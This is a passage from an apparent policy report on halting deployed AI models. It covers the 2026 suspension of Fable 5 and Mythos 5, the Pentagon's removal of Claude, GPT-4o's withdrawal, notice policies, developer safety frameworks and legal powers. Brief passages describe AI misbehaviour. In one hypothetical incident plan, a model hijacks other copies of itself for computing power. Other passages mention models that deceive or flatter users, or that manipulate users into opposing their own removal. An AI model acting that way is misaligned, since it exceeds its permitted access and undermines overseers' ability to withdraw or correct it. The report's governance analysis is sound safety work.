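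### Security and technology firms in June 2026

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, computer security workers were among the loudest to protest. Camille Stewart Gloster, a consultant and former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt would cut short early experimentation with Mythos. She also warned that blunt restrictions could slow software repairs and push staff towards less transparent workarounds.

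Two days after the suspension, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had taken "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. These two claims are in tension. If Mythos found flaws that other models missed, defenders lost a lot, but the model would also have been very useful to an attacker who got hold of it. If other models could find the same flaws, both the risk and the loss were small. The executives could still be right if defenders use such models much more than attackers do, but showing this would require evidence about who the users are. Bloomberg Government gives no figures for lost money or delayed repairs.

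For ordinary programming work, the interruption could be brief. *Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing* is an engineer's account of being in the middle of a task in Claude Code when a banner announced that Fable 5 was unavailable and that the program was falling back to Opus 4.8. The engineer cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer that existing sessions ended with an error, while new ones opened on Opus 4.8 or the account's default model. The engineer places the banner on Friday afternoon, a few hours before the news broke. That is hard to reconcile with Willison still using Fable 5 in Claude Code at 9:01pm Eastern Time, so the account is less reliable on timing than on what users saw.

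Companies that had built Fable 5 into other software had more to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that they look for internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems that called either model. They had to change the model name in each one, and a careful company would also retest it.

Those tests needed repeating when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because the safeguards had changed. A program that had worked in June might now trigger the new classifier.

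### How automatic fallback works and fails

Automatic fallback sends a request to a second model when the first one is unavailable. It can run in an app such as Claude Code, in a customer's own gateway or on the developer's servers. If the software gets an error or no reply, it replaces the model's name with the next one on a list and tries again. The software usually treats the job as done once it gets an answer.

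A substitute model can answer a request and still give a useless result. For example, an insurer's program may expect the value of a claim as a bare number. If the substitute writes "about £4,000", the program either crashes or records the wrong amount. Another substitute might accept only shorter prompts and miss the last pages of a contract, or might refuse a request that the first model accepted. These faults can be worse than an outage, because an outage produces error messages that alert staff.

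Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. If an AI agent has to get 20 steps right in a row and succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes about 82% of its tasks. A substitute that succeeds 95% of the time looks nearly as good on any single step, but finishes only about 36%.

*Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing* calls an untested fallback "a hope, not a control". It recommends running the fallback regularly and logging every change of model so that staff can trace a later drop in quality. This is sensible, but the customer has to maintain tests for two models and repeat them whenever either one changes. A fallback from the same developer also doesn't help if all of that developer's models become unavailable at once, as Anthropic's did for US federal agencies after Trump's order.

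The engineer also recommends keeping an openly downloadable model ready, since a government can't take it away by sending a letter. Moonshot AI published the weights of one such model, Kimi K2.7 Code, the day after the suspension. This is reasonable insurance for a customer, although running a trillion-weight model is expensive. But every abrupt halt gives customers another reason to move to models that nobody can halt, which is an unwelcome side effect for anyone who wants dangerous models to remain stoppable.

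### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon had not yet carried out its threat to blacklist Anthropic. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), people familiar with the dispute thought that if Claude were removed, the military might need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks. Replacing the capability could take twelve months or more.

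They expected most of the work to be in the systems around the model. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model and work out again how to share data in real time with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They would then have to check that the replacement behaved as the military expected. Getting an answer from the new model would prove very little, because an intelligence summary can be fluent and wrong. No equivalent model was already in place. Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to install on the Pentagon's AWS cloud.

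Other estimates were higher. Defense Department users thought replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, according to Capacity. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon planned to finish moving its work off Anthropic's tools by the end of August. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, had switched "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*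 (Prensa Libre, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, says the move was delayed about two months because Claude was in several systems, though the delay seems closer to five weeks based on these dates.

The removal therefore took just over seven months from Trump's order. The three-month estimate was right as a minimum, and the 18-month estimate was too pessimistic, at least about removing Claude. It is less certain that the replacements are as good, because the people vouching for them have an interest in saying so. Michael, who had led the dispute with Anthropic, said troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

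One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours of work on government systems. But the official blamed the difference on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which had no API access and no way to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the new models.

Some defence contractors started replacing Claude sooner. Hegseth's announcement, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), barred them from doing business with Anthropic "effective immediately", and Capital Brief reported within days that some were already switching. Switching may have been easier for them, since software outside a classified network can usually reach several developers' models over the internet.

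The Pentagon kept using a product for seven months after calling its maker a national security risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael described a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative. In September he called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of who made it.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but Altman did not announce that all paying users had the model back until some days later.

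In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the nine days around the removal. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an attachment to it as a companion. One user who worked with it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others wrote of grief for a friend. Demands for rights or a say in the decision appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the rest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. A company can change how it removes a model more easily than it can change people's attachment to it.

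Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% argued that no other model was an adequate substitute. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into categories.

Neither study can show how many users suffered, because Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Users may also be wrong about what they lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors had less empathy. If the paper is right, the distress is still real, but a developer would find it harder to prevent by adjusting the replacement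 model.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred its warmth. By January, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so the percentage was higher among those who could choose it.

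Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API, but on 17 February it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT. The newest remaining snapshot was from November 2024, as Wu notes, so even people with API access lost the later version.

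*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, a model that manipulates its users would be one of the hardest to withdraw, despite the strong case for withdrawing it. OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users after about five days, probably before many people had grown attached to it.

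### Months of notice, or about an hour

Companies that retire a model on schedule try to avoid most of these problems by giving notice. For models launched on Amazon Bedrock from 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. For earlier models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months on Bedrock, including at least six months' notice, though customers may have to pay more during roughly the last three months. Under both policies, AWS does not move customers to a new model automatically, so if a customer does nothing, its requests will fail after the final date.

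AWS's list shows some shorter notice periods. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, the notice period for Claude 3 Haiku ran from 10 October to 13 November 2026. AWS had already retired the model in many other regions, so attentive customers could have anticipated the retirement.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*, and advises customers to test a replacement well before the deadline. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, gives 14 days.

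| Case | Notice |
|---|---|
| Most new models on Bedrock | 6 months |
| Publicly released models from Anthropic | At least 60 days |
| Other new models on Bedrock | 45 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku in three Asian regions of Bedrock | 34 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| Models on DigitalOcean | 14 days |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 69 minutes from the status notice to Willison's first refusal |
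| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None, according to users |

Customers can prepare for a model's withdrawal if they are warned about it. Anthropic had scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 to leave its API on 15 June 2026. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of the company's automation software which model to switch to and warned that any workflow still using Sonnet 4 would fail. Bedrock customers could keep using Sonnet 4 until 14 October. Nobody could give Fable 5's customers a comparable warning before the government's order stopped that model on 12 June.

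A published notice period also protects customers less than it appears to. Fable 5 falls under Bedrock's policy for earlier models, which sets a 12-month minimum, yet AWS cut it off after three days. This was formally a suspension, not a retirement, but customers still lost access until the model returned. AWS now states that one newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including exceptions for safety or compliance. AWS's two policies mention no such exception for other models, so customers could easily assume they will always have months to prepare.

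Companies can further reduce the disruption of a retirement by keeping the model available to some users. OpenAI lets business and education customers turn on selected older models for a limited time, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its app. Neither approach suits a model that is dangerous to everyone, because continued access prolongs the danger.

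### Whether dependence delays withdrawal

The Pentagon's experience is the best evidence that dependence slows withdrawal, since its leaders wanted to remove Claude and still needed seven months. OpenAI's quick restoration of GPT-4o also suggests this, although OpenAI was retiring an old product, not responding to an emergency. Anthropic's resistance in June 2026 is weaker evidence because the company objected mainly to the reasons for the order, and few customers could have depended heavily on a three-day-old model.

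Developers may also give too much weight to the harm that withdrawal does to users. Customers who lose a model complain to its developer immediately, whereas the victims of a cyberattack that used the model may never have heard of the company. A developer also loses revenue during a halt and may bear little of the damage it prevents.

Preparation can make a halt cheaper for customers, which lets the developer act on weaker evidence, and so sooner. In a simplified calculation, a halt is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by the harm the halt would prevent, exceeds the cost of the halt. Suppose a halt would cost customers $10 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm. The developer should then halt the model if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the danger is real. If tested fallbacks can do 80% of the model's work, the cost drops to $2 million and the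 threshold to 0.2%.

OpenAI's April 2025 rollback fits this reasoning because users had a working ChatGPT throughout. The Pentagon's next removal should also be easier now that it uses several models, although it will still have to revalidate each system. Customers bear most of the cost of preparing, and many won't pay to test a substitute they may never need.

Partial restrictions can also reduce the disruption. When the government let Mythos 5 return for approved organisations in late June 2026, many of the security teams that Gloster was worried about could presumably resume their work, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a list of approved organisations before 12 June, those teams might have lost no time. Such a list works when the danger comes from who uses the model, but it would do little about a model that deceives its users,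 because the approved organisations would be deceived too.

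## Plans, legal powers and licence conditions

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government argued for an afternoon over whether to halt Fable 5, then took two weeks to settle who could regain access to Mythos 5. They could have answered some of these questions in advance. A developer can write a plan that names who may halt a model and on what evidence, and a legislature can decide when officials may order a halt and how a developer can challenge the order.

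### A plan for dangerous models already in use

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out one of the fullest public plans, drawing heavily on how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model after releasing it. The paper describes five kinds, which a developer can combine.

| Restriction | What the developer can do | Later example |
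|---|---|---|
| On users | Block some users, or admit only an approved list | Mythos 5's return for approved organisations, June 2026 |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | No prominent case |
| On capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can read, limit how far it acts alone | Fable 5's new classifier, July 2026 |
| On uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model using other software | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare |
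| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power or destroy the weights | Removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

A developer that can only shut a model down has to choose between doing nothing and cutting off every user. Milder restrictions let it act on weaker evidence, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for filtering answers and a high one for a shutdown.

Their plan has four phases. In preparation, the developer lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe, sets a threshold for acting on each, and decides who has the authority to act. During monitoring, it looks for signs that the model has crossed a threshold. In execution, staff first contain the damage, perhaps by closing one user's account, and then repair the cause. In follow-up, they restore the service, ideally after outsiders have tested the repair, and work out why nobody caught the problem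 earlier.

A hypothetical case shows how preparation saves time. At 1am, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. Once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5am, the night team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The team later discovers that the model itself had hijacked other copies to get more computing power.

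O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to keep a record of every organisation that holds the weights, and to require each one to carry out the developer's decisions. Contracts with customers should say that the developer may restrict the model, and should exempt such restrictions from any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Otherwise, the developer could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation. Customers in critical fields should keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

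The plan does not cover models with openly downloadable weights, because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them. An appendix offers a partial remedy. Most large deployments run in big data centres, so a cloud company could shut down an open model on its own machines even though the developer could not. This would not stop someone running the same model on a few GPUs in an office.

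### Which parts later events bore out

Later events have supported the advice about partners. In June 2026 Anthropic could halt Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock only by asking AWS to act, and AWS announced the request the same evening. On the Pentagon's classified networks, by contrast, Anthropic had no power to make the custodian comply.

O'Brien and colleagues also foresaw that identifying the people who use customers' apps might require those customers to check identities and share the results. This difficulty later turned an order about foreigners into a worldwide halt.

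Another worry was that companies would grow less willing to withdraw a model as customers built on it. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model meant to help scientists, after three days. Few customers depended on either of them, or on Fable 5. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, which took seven months, fits the prediction better.

The plan was less accurate about who would make the decision. It mostly has the developer decide and then inform the government, but in June 2026 the government decided and the developer objected. Its shutdown procedures would also have done little about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI lost most of its time before it acted. O'Brien and colleagues admitted that they did not know what to do about harms that are never recognised as a clear incident, and flattery spread over millions of conversations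 is hard to recognise as one.

### What developers have promised

The section "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" in the early-2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's plan for catastrophic risks, covered models already released. Anthropic promised to replace such a model with a less capable one if it found that the model needed stronger safeguards and it could not supply even adequate temporary ones.

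The current policy has no such section. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". O'Brien and colleagues had feared that competition would discourage withdrawals in this way.

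Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes no procedure for withdrawing a released model. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, which leaves the decision open. It commits to delaying deployment in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but a commitment to delay a release does not determine what happens to a model that people already use.

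Some parts of Anthropic's policy would still help in an emergency. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions about deployment, and the officer reviews major contracts with partners. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report explaining why the benefits of its released models justify their risks. A report that failed to justify the risks could lead to a model's withdrawal, though this process would take months.

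In its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company meets new laws, covers what happens after release. Response teams will "investigate and, if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". That could include withdrawing a model, but the section on incidents does not mention withdrawal. The detailed procedures are in a separate incident response plan. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

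METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies, including Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.0 of the framework requires an internal review before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind also expects to update its safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, after release. The framework does not set out steps for withdrawing the model if that argument fails.

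xAI, the developer of Grok, comes closest to describing a halt. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) states that if keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk, "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until a more targeted response is ready. The company may also revoke the accounts of users involved in an incident. The words "may" and "temporarily" make this a description of an option, and xAI sets no deadline for using it.

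These companies may well be able to act faster than their documents suggest. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o without any published promise to do so. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a deadline it has not set, and Anthropic's change of policy shows that a company can also remove a promise when circumstances change.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. General-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

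The Act defines withdrawal more narrowly than everyday usage does, as preventing further supply of a product. Recall means getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it where customers already have it. If a hospital had installed a model on its own servers, a withdrawal would stop other hospitals from buying the model, and a recall would aim to stop this hospital from using it. The difference matters less for a model that people reach over the internet, because the provider can block both existing and new customers at its gateway. The definitions also refer to AI "systems", meaning finished products, whereas Article 93 concerns the models inside them, so lawyers could dispute how the definitions apply.

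Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for safety measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not expressly apply this condition to withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". It sets no deadline for the Commission or the provider. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

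These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks as the "first tool of choice" and says formal powers may follow if the talks are not enough. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, likewise describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases. The power is clear, but the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to withdraw a model so far. Starting with informal talks also suits a slowly developing problem better than an emergency.

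The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the power applies to providers wherever they are headquartered. But it covers only their business in the EU, so a provider could comply and keep running the same model in the United States. The request also goes to the provider, not to a cloud company that holds a copy of the model, so the provider would still have to get that company to act.

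Most of the relevant developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the measures that signatories should take, as necessary, when a model's risks are no longer acceptable. Most signatories' own public policies are less explicit about this.

European officials have used data-protection law to halt a chatbot quickly. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about a month later, after making changes. A location filter was enough to comply because the order applied to people in Italy, regardless of nationality.

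### The American order of June 2026 as law

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter is the fastest of the powers described here because it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model, so the letter's legal basis is perhaps the least certain of these powers.

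The government had to identify something that Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave the servers when someone uses a model over the internet, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon, but that would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The last possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export, although the rules have not traditionally treated online software this way.

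Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against that last theory. The deemed export rule applies when someone in the United States "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers, but not its weights, design or code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

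The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal its abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the essay points out that a skilled person can, with much effort, turn an ordinary finished program back into something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export. It is therefore hard to see why the risk of distillation should be enough to create a deemed export.

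The letter also applied a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, to foreigners from all countries. Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein found the legal basis "plausible" on its face. Based on the published text, the doubts seem stronger than the government's case, at least for foreigners who use the model inside the United States.

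Congress could remove much of the doubt by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to settle the question.

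The order directly bound only Anthropic, but it could also affect Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might make a deemed export if its foreign staff used a controlled model through an internal tool, or if its software sent requests to the model automatically. The government continued to have influence after it lifted the controls. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic said that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, and that the company would coordinate with officials before extending access to other partners.

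### Orders to delete a model or change what it does

An export order can stop people from using a model but leave the weights untouched. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has made companies delete the models themselves. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained facial-recognition software on users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models and algorithms built from those pictures, and had to confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2022 the FTC required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built with children's data it had collected improperly.

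These orders followed long investigations and settled claims about how a company had obtained data or what it had told consumers, not about how dangerous a model was. Applying such an order to a popular language model would be much harder, because the developer would have to account for copies held by several cloud companies, and its sworn statement would cover only what it knew.

State officials can also demand a narrower change. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand after Grok produced sexual images of real people, and Arizona's opened an investigation. Federal agencies kept using Grok in the meantime. A demand like California's concerns particular outputs, so a company could meet it by adding a filter and keep the model running. If the company refuses, the state has to persuade a court to intervene.

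### What California and New York chose

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and to have it in place before they began training. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded and were running independently. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

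A less famous part of SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run a model covered by the bill. This requirement would have applied to some copies that the developer did not control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

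The following year, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not require them to be able to shut a model down. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

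SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour could be penalized for taking two hours, while a company that says only that it "may" withdraw the model takes much less legal risk. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by addressing SB 53 in a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

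The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A state could learn of a dangerous model through either law, but neither gives officials a direct power to order a halt.

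| Power | Who may act | What they may require | How fast | Copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No deadline; normally after talks | Those supplied in the EU |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | A licence before foreigners get access | Immediately | The developer's service and its partners' |
| FTC settlement orders | FTC | Deletion of models built on improperly obtained data | 90 days for Everalbum, after an investigation | The company's own |
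| SB 1047, vetoed | California | Ability to carry out a full shutdown | "Promptly" | Those the developer controls, and those on large rented clusters |
| SB 53 | California | A published framework and incident reports | Reports within 15 days or 24 hours | No power to halt |
| RAISE Act | New York | A published framework and incident reports | Reports within 72 hours | No power to halt |

### What a data-centre licence could require

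None of the laws in force requires a developer to be able to halt a model within a set time. A government could make this a condition of licensing the large data centres that run popular models. This would also solve part of the problem of models run by partners, because the licence would bind whoever runs the machines, including a cloud company that holds another developer's weights.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Its example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which began to introduce record-keeping duties but was later revoked by President Trump. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks on unusual customers, such as a new customer renting more than 1,000 chips for three months, and a direct telephone line between cloud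 companies and the authorities.

A licence could first require the operator to keep a register of copies of each large model, recording where the weights and backups are, who can delete them, and which tuned versions customers have made. Regulators would have to keep the register secret, since thieves could use it to find the weights. The operator might also not know what a customer is running on rented machines, because cloud companies promise not to look. It would then have to rely on customers' declarations, which could be false.

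The operator should also name a person who can order a halt, and a deputy to be on duty whenever that person is not. The dispute over how long officials took to reach Anthropic's leaders in June 2026 shows why this is needed. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to act without first contacting the chief executive, and protection from dismissal for a halt ordered in good faith. They also need a way to confirm that an official's order is genuine, or a criminal could shut down a rival's service by impersonating an official.

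A separate time limit for each step would prevent an operator from claiming success after finishing only the easiest step. The limits below are illustrative.

| Step | Possible limit | Why it seems achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Block new requests | 15 minutes after a valid order | Cloudflare has spread a setting worldwide in about a minute, and Google an off switch in about 15 |
| End running requests | 1 hour, or at once in an emergency | PayPal allows an hour for voice calls to finish |
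| Restore an earlier version | 24 hours | OpenAI took about this long with GPT-4o, without an outage |
| Delete stored copies, if ordered | 30 days | Everalbum had 90 days, but for a less urgent reason |
| Test every channel | First results in a day, repeated for a week | Outsiders can send hundreds of test requests in hours |

The limit for deletion is the least certain, and it should apply only when somebody has specifically ordered deletion.

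The shorter the time limit for restoring an earlier version, the more spare capacity an operator needs. If each batch takes 700 seconds, as in the earlier invented example of a rollback, a four-hour limit leaves time for 20 batches, so the operator must be able to spare 5% of its servers at the busiest time of day. A one-hour limit leaves time for only five batches and requires 20%. For a fleet of 16,000 GPUs, that means 3,200 to spare at the peak instead of 800. Regulators could therefore reasonably require a very fast block, which needs no extra chips, and accept a slower rollback.

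Regular drills with a dummy model would show whether the operator can meet the limits. Requiring the operator to publish how long each step took would also fill a gap in the public evidence.

The developer's contracts with partners would need matching terms that require each partner to act on a genuine instruction at any hour, confirm in writing when it has blocked the model, and tell the developer about any fine-tuned copies. Military customers would probably refuse these terms. A licence could instead require them to have their own off switch and, if they ignored a warning from the developer, to explain why to an independent official.

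A licensing system works only for data centres that the government knows about. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, examines controls much broader than licensing the largest known sites. All the plans it considers require substantial control over computing power, by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacturing. Most also rely on techniques that are far from ready to use. The paper recommends starting to track AI hardware soon, because tracking will become harder as chips spread.

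### Objections to a power to halt

Many critics of the June order feared that officials would abuse such a power. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, noted that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The US government, which was fighting the developer in court, then disabled the model within a day of a company's complaint, using a tool designed for foreign adversaries. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available, and noted that the White House had ruled out mandatory licensing only ten days earlier. Some Europeans worried that Washington could use the same power against them. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replied that the order might have been misguided, but nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies.

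The usual proposal is to put the power into law and limit it. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes his call for mandatory tests by a qualified third party. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

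A right to sue would not be enough. Legion Legaltech filed its case 11 days after the order, when customers had already been without the model for more than a week. Automatic expiry would protect developers better. An emergency order could lapse after, say, seven days unless officials gave written reasons and an independent panel agreed to extend it. This would limit the damage from a malicious order, though not prevent one, and would force officials to show their evidence quickly.

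The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises an objection similar to Anthropic's, that a government could find a reason for a halt whenever somebody reports a vulnerability. False alarms would be a problem even with honest officials. Suppose developers receive 200 reports of jailbreaks in a year, and one of them reveals a grave danger. If officials have a 90% chance of recognising that one and mistakenly judge only 5% of the others to be grave, they would order about ten needless halts that year and probably one necessary halt.

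Officials could reduce the harm from false alarms by using milder restrictions first. In the calculation above, they might respond to most alarms by asking for a new filter or limiting the model to known customers, and order a full halt only when a second, independent test confirmed the danger. Medical trials offer a partial model. O'Brien and colleagues describe how several companies paused trials of Covid-19 vaccines and treatments when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product was responsible. An independent board then investigated and recommended whether to restart. Such pauses can take longer to end when many authorities have to agree, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

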